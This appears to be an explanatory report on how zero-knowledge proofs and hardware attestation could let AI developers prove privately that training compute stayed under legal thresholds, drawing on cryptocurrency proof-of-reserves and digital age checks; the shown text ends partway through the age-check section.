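# Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation for private compliance with AI compute rules

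## What would a private proof of compute compliance have to show?

Several governments now attach legal duties to AI models based on how much computing went into training them. A private proof of compliance would let a developer convince a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state that it had followed such a rule, without handing over the model, the training data or the methods. The tools come from cryptography and secure chip design, and engineers built them mostly for purposes unrelated to AI.

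Suppose a developer has trained a language model with 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that software cuts text into). A rule limits the training to 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer stayed below the limit and wants to show this to a regulator that has no particular reason to take its word. But competitors could use the model's size to estimate roughly what it costs to run, a list of the training data might invite lawsuits, and the training recipe may account for most of the company's lead.

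### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.

For most language models a rule of thumb comes close to the true figure:

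training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a simple origin. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

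Meta published the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can check its training compute. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The same formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the developer with 600 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens.

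One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they sustained. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 69 days for a run the size of Llama's. The two counts should be close but not identical, because developers often have chips calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the formula doesn't count the repeated work.

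The formula also shows why the developer cannot publish its total without revealing more about the model. Anyone who knew that the total was 7.2 × 10^25 and knew roughly the number of tokens could calculate the model's approximate size by division. A yes-or-no answer about compliance reveals much less.

A yes-or-no proof of compliance depends on what the rule counts as training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. California counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward)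 and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

Suppose our developer spent another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The developer's total depends on which of these activities a rule counts. Pre-training alone is 7.2 × 10^25. Including the activities that California names brings the total to 9.2 × 10^25. Including the synthetic data as well, as the EU would, brings it to 1.07 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

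### Where the law draws lines, and who checks

Under current laws that use compute thresholds, a developer can legally exceed the threshold but takes on duties by doing so. A developer that claims to be below the threshold is therefore claiming that those duties do not apply to it. A hard cap on training compute would more likely come from an international agreement, and the incentive to cheat would be stronger under such a cap.

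Under the EU's rule (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also put a model in that class by its own decision, including after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold as technology changes.

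California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires a developer releasing a frontier model to publish details such as a website, contact details, the release date, languages and intended uses, but the list doesn't include a compute figure.

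New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, uses the same 10^26 definition as California's law. It raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The statement must identify the company and give its addresses, main owners and contacts. Compute is again not among the required items, although the office may ask for more information.

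South Korea's position is less clear because two accounts of it are hard to reconcile. The U.S. Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists 10^26 FLOP as one of several criteria for extra safety duties under a law in force since January 2026, with fines mostly on hold for at least a year. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a final decree that lacks the operational provisions in the drafts.

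For the most part, developers check their own compute totals. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) states that enforcement "rests on self-reporting" because no technical means of verifying training exists. Even self-reporting may overstate what the American laws require. SB 53 places its duties on developers above the compute threshold, so a company that believes it is below the threshold files nothing, and there is no declaration to test.

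Sometimes the developer does not know how much compute was used either. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba lets others download and adapt. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used, so a company that fine-tunes Qwen and its regulator may both be unable to tell whether the combined total has passed 10^26.

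*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That requirement takes effect in January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California may follow. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory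 independent verification through training, development and deployment, but this is not yet law.

For a company and its own government, it may be sufficient to have an auditor read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement. This doesn't work when the two sides cannot agree on an auditor, as is likely between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says hardware-based checks are attractive mainly in such cases. It also warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as a computing site's location or capacity, can reveal strategic information.

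### Four claims in one

The statement "this developer stayed below the limit" contains four claims, and a method can establish one of them without establishing the others.

If a developer claims that its hidden figures multiply and add up to less than 10^26, the proof must show that they do. Checking this arithmetic is the easiest part, and anyone could do it with a calculator if the figures were not secret.

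The inputs also have to be true. If the developer enters 10 trillion tokens when it used 20 trillion, the formula correctly computes 3.6 × 10^25 from a false input. An ordinary auditor would catch this by looking at the data, but the developer wants to keep the data private. Evidence from outside the developer's control, called an anchor here, therefore has to tie the figures to what the machines did.

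The proof would also have to show coverage, meaning that the count includes all the relevant computing. This is partly a legal problem. Curl raises the case of distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can rival the teacher with far less training compute of its own, so a rule that ignores the teacher's compute is easy to get around. The problem is also physical, because a developer can account fully and honestly for one data centre while training in another that it never mentions. It can also rent capacity abroad, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes as a way around checks that depend on where chips are.

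Finally, the check must show the verifier that the total is below 10^26 and reveal as little else as possible. This standard is called minimal disclosure.

Cryptography is very good at checking the arithmetic and keeping the data secret, because both tasks involve only numbers and messages. It cannot establish from the developer's own figures alone that the inputs are true or the count is complete, because those are facts about physical data centers. Most of the difficulty in private compliance lies in establishing these facts. SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun training and only intends to pass the threshold, and no record of past computing can show what a company intends.

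### Fixing the question and the data

The prover, usually the developer or the data centre operator, makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. Before any check, they have to agree on a predicate, which is an exactly worded yes-or-no question about the hidden data. "Was total training compute below 10^26 operations?" leaves too much open, as the synthetic-data example shows. The predicate also has to specify which activities count, whether a teacher or base model's compute is included, and what period the total covers.

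The prover must also be unable to change the data once it knows what the verifier will examine. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and altering one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash or recover a file from its hash.

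A commitment uses this to fix data without revealing it. The developer appends a long random number to its parameter count, hashes the two together and gives the hash to the regulator. If the developer later reveals the count and the random number, the regulator can hash them again and check that the result matches. Without the random number, the regulator could work out the count by hashing plausible model sizes one by one until one matched, because there are few enough to try.

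Suppose a training run's log has a million entries, one for each step. The developer hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash is left. This hash, called the Merkle root, commits the developer to the whole log. To open entry 412,000, the developer reveals that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up. A million entries make about 20 levels, so the regulator needs only the entry and about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes of hashes, to recompute the root and confirm that the entry was in the log when the developer committed to it. Mixing a random number into each entry before hashing keeps the others hidden.

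A developer can commit to a fabricated log as easily as to an accurate one, and the regulator can't tell the difference from the root. But the commitment keeps the developer from changing the log later. This matters most when the developer has to hand over commitments during the run, before it knows which entries the regulator will want to open.

Three families of method build on these pieces. Zero-knowledge proofs let the prover show that committed data satisfy the predicate without revealing anything else. Checkable records of training, which researchers often call proofs of training, preserve enough evidence during a run for a verifier to test later whether the stated procedure produced the model. Hardware attestation has a secure chip sign a report of which code was loaded and on what device, so the verifier relies on the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer's word. These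 methods can be combined. Peigné and colleagues propose that developers commit to intermediate results during training, prove in zero knowledge that the calculations were correct, and check them against observed network traffic between machines.

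## How can a proof show that a secret number is below a limit?

A regulator with access to a developer's records could add up the figures and compare the total with the limit. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer adds up the figures privately and gives the regulator a file that shows the total is below the limit. Cryptographers worked out the idea in the mid-1980s, and it also applies to many other computations.

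Every such proof involves a public function f, a public value x and a secret w, called the witness. The prover shows that it knows a w for which f(w) = x. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, apply this to AI rules and point out that f can be any function, even a training run. For a compute limit, w would be the log of operations, and f would check that the log matches a commitment the regulator already holds and that its entries add up to less than the limit.

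A proof system needs completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness, which protects the regulator, means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance, such as one in 2^128, of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge, which protects the developer, means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that it exists. A system can have either of these last two properties without the other.

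Many practical systems are SNARKs, which are short proofs that are quick to check and need no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. A zkSNARK also hides the private inputs. A SNARK's soundness is guaranteed only against a prover with limited computing power, so it depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve.

### A range proof in small numbers

Suppose a training run has three steps that use 3, 4 and 2 operations, and the limit is 12. The developer wants to show that the total is at most 12 without revealing any of the counts or their sum.

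The hash commitments described earlier don't help with the adding, because the hashes of 3 and 4 have no usable relationship to the hash of 7. The developer can instead use a Pedersen commitment, which takes two fixed public numbers, g and h. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and calculates g^m × h^r, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. This example uses the prime 607, with g = 64 and h = 122, but real systems use far larger numbers.

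With these choices, 64^101 and 122^101 both leave a remainder of 1, so the exponents start again from zero at 101. The hidden numbers therefore follow arithmetic modulo 101, where 101 is the same as 0 and −3 is the same as 98.

The developer commits to 3, 4 and 2 using the random numbers 2, 3 and 1, which gives the commitments 214, 448 and 151. The regulator multiplies these commitments and gets a remainder of 329. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 329 must be a commitment to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, with the random number 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The regulator now has a commitment to the total without knowing the total itself.

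The regulator can also calculate a commitment to the slack, which is the limit minus the total. It divides 64^12 by 329 (division also works with remainders) and gets 93. The developer knows that 93 hides a slack of 3, and only has to prove that the slack isn't negative.

But modulo 101 there are no negative numbers. If the total were 15, the slack would be −3, which appears as 98. The developer therefore has to show that the slack is small, by writing it in four binary digits (bits), which cover the numbers from 0 to 15. The slack of 3 is 0011, but 98 needs seven bits.

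The bits of 3, from lowest to highest, are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The developer commits to each bit separately, and with suitable random numbers (37, 7, 5 and 3) the commitments are 342, 339, 549 and 311. The regulator checks that 342 × 339^2 × 549^4 × 311^8 leaves a remainder of 93, which confirms that the four hidden values, weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8, add up to the slack.

The developer must also show that each hidden value b is a bit, or it could put 98 in the lowest place and zeros in the rest. The condition to prove is b(b − 1) = 0. Modulo a prime, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so b must be 0 or 1.

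The commitment is a power of h if b is 0, and becomes one after division by g if b is 1. To prove that b is 0 or 1 without opening the commitment, the developer has to show that it knows the exponent of h in one of these two cases, without revealing which.

We start with a single case, in which the developer wants to show that it knows an s for which D = h^s. It picks a random k and sends A = h^k. The regulator replies with a random challenge c, the developer answers with z = k + cs, and the regulator checks that h^z = A × D^c. A developer that could answer two different challenges for the same A could calculate s from the two answers. A developer that doesn't know s can therefore answer at most one challenge for each A, and in this example its chance of receiving that challenge is 1 in 101.

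The regulator learns nothing about s, because it could have written a conversation like this by itself by choosing c and z first and then calculating the A that fits. The developer uses the same trick to hide which case is true. It fakes the conversation for the false case in advance and holds a real one for the true case. The two challenges must add up to the number the regulator sends, so the developer can fake only one conversation.

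The developer usually replaces the regulator's challenge with a hash of everything it has sent so far. This method, called Fiat–Shamir, turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later.

The step counts need range proofs too. Without them, a developer whose steps used 8 and 7 operations could add a fake third entry of 98. The sum would be 113, which is 12 modulo 101, so the proof would pass. If each count must also fit in four bits, three counts add up to at most 45, and no total above 12 can produce a slack between 0 and 15.

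The same proof works for limits as large as those in real rules. Any number up to 10^26 fits in 87 bits, and with a typical prime the arithmetic wraps around only at about 10^75 or later.

### From one sum to a whole program

Besides proof of a sum, a regulator may want proof that the developer calculated the counts correctly from a description of the model. To prove that a program ran correctly, the prover turns it into equations like b(b − 1) = 0. Additions and multiplications translate directly. A choice between two values p and q becomes bp + (1 − b)q, where b is 0 or 1. For harder operations, the prover supplies the answer and includes equations that only a correct answer satisfies. For example, *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) describes how to show that a number X isn't zero. The prover supplies a number H for which X × H = 1, and no such H exists if X is zero. Cryptographers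 call the resulting network of additions and multiplications an arithmetic circuit.

A realistic program produces so many equations that checking them one by one would take the verifier too long. A method called sum-check lets the verifier confirm a very long sum while calculating very little. The three step counts are enough to show how it works.

Adding a zero makes four entries, 3, 4, 2 and 0, which can be placed at the corners of a square, at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula f(x,y) = 3 − x + y − 3xy gives the right entry at each corner and also has a value at every other point. The developer claims that the four corner values add up to 9.

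1. The developer adds f(x,0) and f(x,1), which gives 7 − 5x, and sends this line to the regulator. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 2, which add up to 9 as they should.
2. The regulator picks a random x, say 10. The line gives −43 there, which is 58 modulo 101. The developer now has to show that f(10,0) + f(10,1) = 58.
3. The developer sends f(10,y) = −7 − 29y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to −43, as they should. The regulator picks a random y, say 20, where the line gives 19.
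4. The regulator checks that f(10,20) really is 19.

If the developer had claimed a total of 8, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the regulator's random x. The developer would then have to defend another false claim, and the last step would expose it. Each round halves the number of entries, so a million entries take 20 rounds. For the final check, the developer uses a commitment to f that lets it prove a single value without revealing the rest.

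Sum-check doesn't hide anything by itself. The first line equals 7 at x = 0, which reveals the sum of the first two secret counts, so designers mix in random values to mask it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, note that many systems for neural networks build on sum-check because it suits computations arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output and reduces it, layer by layer, to a claim about the input.

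A long computation may also involve more equations than a prover can hold in memory at once. Recursion avoids this problem. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it has checked an earlier proof. After the first step, the developer proves that the running total is 3. After the second, it proves that it holds a valid proof for a total of 3 and that adding 4 gives 7. After the third, it proves in the same way that the total is 9, and the regulator needs to check only this last proof. The developer can hide every running total in a commitment.

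A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, spares programmers from writing circuits by hand, which is slow and error-prone. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. The zkVM runs an ordinary program and records the state of its simulated processor after each instruction. A fixed set of equations defines what each kind of instruction may do to that state. The prover then shows that the whole record satisfies the equations, and the verifier can check the proof in milliseconds even if the program ran for hours.

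Researchers at Google used a zkVM in 2026 to prove a claim that closely resembles a compute limit. They had designed a quantum circuit that forms the core of an attack on the cryptography behind Bitcoin, and wanted to show how few operations it needs without publishing it. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), proves that a secret circuit with a published hash needs at most 17 million operations, including at most 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive kind.

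A circuit that does nothing would also meet those limits, so the proof had to show that the circuit worked. The program inside the zkVM ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or about one in 2^130. Similarly, a proof that training compute was below a limit means little unless the log belongs to the model in question.

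### False inputs and faulty equations

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve the problem of the misreported token count, because a developer that commits to false step counts still gets a valid proof about those false counts.

The equations can also be too weak. Suppose a circuit needs the square root of 25, and the equations check only that the number the prover supplies gives 25 when squared. Modulo 101, both 5 and 96 pass this check, because 96 is the same as −5. A dishonest prover can choose whichever suits it. Engineers call such a circuit under-constrained. Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because an honest prover would never run into it.

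This kind of mistake is common. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 reported vulnerabilities in SNARK systems and found 99 in circuits, 95 of which were under-constrained. Of all 141, 124 threatened soundness and only three threatened secrecy, so on this record the regulator is at more risk than the developer. Most of the reports came from security audits, and many had no demonstrated attack, so the counts are better evidence of where auditors find mistakes than of how often anyone exploits them.

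zkVMs let many programs share one set of equations, which experts can examine closely, but those equations have had flaws too. Wen and colleagues built an automated tester and found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, whose developers have since patched them all. Among the older bugs they used as a benchmark was a missing range check, much like the omission that would let 98 pass as a slack. Their tool caught 25 of 37 known bugs, against 5 for the best earlier tool. That is a big improvement, but a system that passes the test could still have a serious flaw.

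AI tools are also finding such bugs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their AI auditor found a critical flaw in a code library for one zkVM, which the developers then fixed. Programs that used the library could have accepted false claims, although the core proving system was not at fault.

Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that the first version of Google's proof could also prove false claims. The team produced a valid proof that the attack needed none of the computationally demanding operations, which is impossible. The zkVM had worked correctly, but the program Google ran in it contained mistakes, which Google corrected in April. The team's claim was obviously false, whereas a developer forging a compute proof would choose a believable total.

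A forged proof looks the same as a genuine one, and the data that would expose it are secret. Wen and colleagues cite a flaw discovered in 2018 in the cryptocurrency Zcash. Until an upgrade removed the flaw, it could have let an attacker create unlimited hidden coins. A regulator that learns of a similar flaw can't tell from past proofs alone which ones were false, but it can ask the developer for new proofs made with corrected software if the developer has kept the data behind its commitments.

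### If someone breaks the cryptography

The Pedersen commitments in the example depend on nobody knowing how g and h are related. With such small numbers, it is easy to find that 64^9 and 122^4 both leave a remainder of 308. A commitment to 9 is therefore also a commitment to 0 with a different random number. For example, the regulator's 329, which hid a total of 9 with the random number 6, is also a valid commitment to a total of 0 with the random number 10. A developer that can find such relations in a real system can prove false claims about the numbers it has committed to.

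The total stays hidden, however, even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every total from 0 to 100 fits the value 329 with some random number. Groth16, a widely used zkSNARK with very short proofs, protects secrets equally well. Encrypted data lack this protection, so if the developer also sent the regulator encrypted logs and someone kept a copy, a later break in the encryption could expose them.

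A break in the cryptography discovered in 2030 can expose secrets from any year if the encrypted data still exist, but it doesn't help anyone forge a proof that the regulator received in 2026. The regulator still needs to know when forgery became possible, and whoever finds a weakness may not disclose it. Rival states would have particular reason to worry about undisclosed weaknesses.

Groth16 relies on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Babbush and colleagues note that such a computer could forge their own proof about quantum attacks. Groth16 also needs a setup phase that creates a secret value, which the participants have to destroy because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Two states that distrust each other would therefore have to run the setup together.

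STARKs, another family of proofs, avoid both problems because they can rest on hash functions alone. The prover expands its record into a much longer table, so that a violated equation anywhere causes errors in a large share of the entries. It commits to the table with a Merkle root, and the verifier opens a random sample of entries. STARKs are larger and take longer to check, and they aren't automatically zero-knowledge. Google's zkVM first produced STARKs that didn't fully hide their inputs, so the researchers wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof. This hid the inputs and shortened the proof, but made it depend on elliptic curves again.

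Some companies are already preparing for quantum computers. Chowdhary (2026), in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, reports that the blockchain company LayerZero has added a hash-based prover to its zkVM, alongside one based on lattices, a different area of mathematics. Cryptographers expect both kinds of prover to withstand quantum attacks.

Quantum computers may not be the only threat. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether any proof system is affected. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

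For a compliance scheme that has to last many years, the choice of commitment may matter as much as the choice of proof. A developer that has kept its training logs can make a new proof when an old proof system fails. But if its original commitments relied on elliptic curves and someone has broken those, the developer can open the commitments to any numbers, and a new proof about them is worthless. A Merkle root made with a hash function that remains unbroken would still bind the developer to the original data.

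## What have cryptocurrency reserves and age checks shown about such proofs?

Since 2023, cryptocurrency exchanges have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that they hold enough coins to repay their customers. A phone can now prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth. In both cases, a valid proof means little if the hidden data are false or incomplete, so something besides cryptography must keep the prover honest. Exchanges rely on their customers for this, and age checks rely on the authority that issued the identity document.

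### Adding up what an exchange owes

An exchange, much like a bank, pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and shows each customer a balance on a website. If thieves take some of the coins, the exchange can hide the loss until customers try to withdraw more than it has left. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt after losing more than $450 million of its customers' money.

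A solvent exchange holds at least as much as it owes. Its holdings are easier to check than its debts, because the blockchain, a public ledger, records how many coins each address holds, and whoever has an address's private key can sign a message to prove control of it. In 2011 Mt. Gox answered its critics by moving more than 420,000 bitcoin in one transaction. That showed what the company had, but its debts were recorded only in its own database.

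The bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed letting customers check an exchange's debts with a Merkle tree that also adds up balances. For example, the exchange might owe four customers 5, 3, 7 and 2 coins.

1. The exchange hashes each customer's balance together with a customer number and a random number. It puts the four balances and their hashes at the bottom of the tree.
2. It joins the entries in pairs. Each pair gets the sum of its balances, here 8 and 9, and a hash of that sum and the two hashes below.
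3. It joins the two pairs in the same way, which gives a total of 17 and a single hash. The exchange publishes both.
4. The first customer receives her random number, her neighbour's balance and hash, and the sum and hash of the other pair. From these she recalculates the top of the tree and compares it with the published one.

If they match, the exchange has counted her 5 coins. But she has also learned that her neighbour has 3 coins and that the other two customers have 9 between them, and the total is now public.

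In *Provisions*, Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) showed how to hide all of this. The exchange publishes a Pedersen commitment to each balance, so anyone can calculate a commitment to the total debt. Range proofs stop the exchange from inventing a fifth customer with −5 coins, which would reduce its apparent debt from 17 to 12. Fake customers with positive balances do no harm, because they only make the exchange appear to owe more.

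Each entry also includes a commitment to the customer's username. Otherwise the exchange could show the same entry to two customers who each have 5 coins and count those 5 coins only once.

To hide what it holds, the exchange picks a large set of addresses from the blockchain, most of which belong to other people. It commits to a total and proves in zero knowledge that this total is the sum of the balances at the addresses whose keys it knows, without revealing which addresses those are. It then uses the two commitments to prove that it holds at least as much as it owes, just as a developer would prove that a total is within a limit.

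Dagher and colleagues tested the system on one server with up to 2 million customers. The proof took a few hours and was less than 20 gigabytes, while a customer could check her own entry in under 10 milliseconds. The calculation needs the exchange's private keys, which is a practical difficulty because a careful exchange keeps them offline.

### Catching a missing customer

The exchange can still leave customers out of the sum. *PoRv2* (2025), a security firm's account of its own reserve system, gives this as the reason for combining the proof of the sum with a Merkle tree in which customers can check that they are included.

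Only customers whom the exchange left out can detect the omission, so the system depends on how many customers check. If a random 1% of customers check and the exchange has omitted 500 accounts, the chance that nobody notices is at most 0.99^500, or about 1 in 150. If the exchange has omitted only its largest account, the chance is 99%. Dagher and colleagues expect customers with large balances to check more often, because they have more to lose. The exchange must also be unable to predict who will check, or it could omit customers who never check.

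A customer who finds her balance missing can complain, but she can't prove what the exchange owes her, because she logs in with a password and has no cryptographic evidence of the debt. A customer with a grudge could also make the same complaint falsely. Dagher and colleagues concluded that cryptography could not settle such disputes and that the law would probably have to.

In practice, customers may not be checking very much. In *verify proof of reserves*, a blogger who tried to test several exchanges reported that Kraken let customers download only their own path through the tree and supplied neither the full proof data nor code to verify it. Customers could click through to a message that the site had found their account, which the blogger dismissed as "proof-of-reserve theater". *LPOR* (2026), which proposes a simpler system, also lists poor usability among the main weaknesses of the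 widely used Merkle-tree proofs.

### The systems at Binance and OKX

Many exchanges began publishing proofs after FTX, one of the largest, collapsed in November 2022. Binance introduced a Merkle tree that month. Its entries were hashes of customers' holdings, with no sums attached, so balances stayed private but nobody could confirm the total. Binance later acknowledged that an exchange using this design could also have added fake accounts with negative balances.

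In 2023 Binance added zk-SNARKs to its proof of reserves. Its circuit checks that the published totals include every balance in the tree and that no customer's account is worth less than zero overall. It can't require every balance to be positive, because customers borrow. A customer with $10,000 on deposit who borrows a coin worth $1,000 and sells it has a balance of −1 in that coin, but her account is still worth $10,000. A review by the security firm Hacken, *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023), found a flaw in the circuit that could have let fake customers hide almost unlimited debt. Binance then fixed the flaw.

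The computation was too large for a single proof, so Binance divided its customers into batches of 864. A server with 32 processor cores needed about 110 seconds for each batch, and anyone could verify the result in less than a millisecond. Binance planned to run 1,000 such servers for two hours, at a cost of about $1,000.

Binance's proofs hide less than *Provisions* would, keeping only individual accounts secret. The company publishes its totals, which customers can compare with the coins at its known addresses. The design also relied on a setup phase like the one Groth16 needs, and Binance was still working to spread that setup among several parties when it introduced the system.

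OKX, another large exchange, uses STARKs, which need no such setup. In its 28th consecutive report, OKX (2025) put its main reserves at $28.1 billion in February 2025. It held 104% of what it owed customers in bitcoin, 102% in ether and in the dollar-linked token USDT, and 100% in USDC, another dollar token. Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026), an AI-written news report of 13 November, gives the latest figures for Binance. Its USDT ratio was 104.3%, with a surplus of 1.06 billion, implying that customers held about 25 billion. Customers were still waiting for the proofs that would let them check their own accounts.

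### Valid proofs with something missing

Binance's response to a theft in late October 2026 shows how a valid proof can leave out a known shortfall. Hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion. Binance took a snapshot of its reserves of ten major tokens at the start of 31 October. Later that day, Binance (2026) announced that it had replaced about 90% of the stolen assets with its own money and that all ten tokens were fully backed. The assets it had not replaced, worth roughly $630 million, were all in tokens outside the snapshot.

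A proof about the ten tokens could therefore pass while the exchange was short of others. Binance was open about this and had set aside money to buy the tokens it lacked, but a less candid exchange could have published the same proof and said nothing about what it left out.

The full proof took 40 to 50 hours to compute, so customers had only the published figures for about two days. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reports that Binance announced on 2 November that the proof was complete. According to the report, such a proof doesn't cover unrelated company debts, and a good result for 31 October can't guarantee that customers will be able to withdraw funds on 3 November.

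Company debts are a particular problem because nobody can tell if they are missing. A customer can check that the tree includes her balance, but it has no entry for a bank that has lent money to the exchange.

Binance also told customers in early 2026 that its earlier ratios had been too high, because the account balances in the calculation had left out Binance's own assets, as reported in TradeInformer's *Binance updates Proof of Reserves policy in “commitment to transparency”*. Suppose an exchange's wallets contain 100 coins that belong to customers and 5 of its own. The ratio is correctly calculated as 105% if only the customers' coins count as balances, and as 100% if all the coins do. The correction is hard to reconcile with Binance's *Proof of Reserves*, an undated explanation for customers, which states that the reserves don't include the company's own holdings. Wallet balances alone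 can't resolve the discrepancy, because they don't show who owns the coins.

For the same reason, an exchange can borrow coins for the day of the snapshot. Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the United States, warned about this in March 2023. PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) is mainly about reports that exchanges commission from accountants and other firms. It warns that the procedures probably don't address a company's debts or reveal whether it has borrowed the assets, and that the reports don't show what happened to the coins afterwards. In some of these engagements, the exchange's management chooses which procedures the outside firm will carry out. The staff concluded that the reports provide no "meaningful assurance".

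Cryptography can prevent one form of borrowing, in which two exchanges use the same coins in their proofs. An extension of *Provisions* makes each exchange publish a disguised tag for every address it controls. The same address always produces the same tag, so an auditor can spot the overlap without learning the address. Both proofs have to use the same blockchain snapshot, or the exchanges could move the coins between proofs. But the tags can't detect coins that a wealthy friend lends to only one exchange. Dagher and colleagues consider this problem fundamental, because holding a key proves control of the coins, but no system can prove that the holder intends to pay customers with them.

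Outside auditors could in principle examine loans and company debts, but exchanges have had trouble keeping auditors. Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars in November 2022. Mazars reported that Binance's bitcoin reserves exceeded what it owed customers, and the report quickly drew criticism. Reuters' *Auditing firm Mazars pauses work for crypto clients* (2022) reported that the firm suspended all its work for the industry on 16 December. Binance told Michigan Public (2022) that several other auditors, including the four largest accounting firms, had turned it down. Two months later, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) reported that a full audit would be delayed.

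Crypto.com, which had also used Mazars, never replaced its report. *Crypto.com's Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions* (Smith, 2026) found that the public version still showed balances from December 2022 on 1 December 2026. The report may have been correct when Mazars checked it, but it doesn't show the exchange's position four years later.

### From a signed document to "over 18"

Age checks avoid the problem of false inputs in a different way. Someone else has already checked the fact and signed it.

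Many countries and American states now issue identity documents that people keep on their phones. The issuing authority combines each item, such as the name, the date of birth or a statement that the holder is over 18, with a random number and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes. The phone can reveal the "over 18" item and keep the others hidden, much as a developer can reveal one entry in a committed log.

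This alone would hide the holder's name from a website, but it wouldn't make her anonymous. The signature and the list of hashes are the same at every visit, so they work like a serial number. Two websites that compared their records could tell that the same person had visited both, a problem privacy engineers call linkability. If she had given her name to one, the other could learn it.

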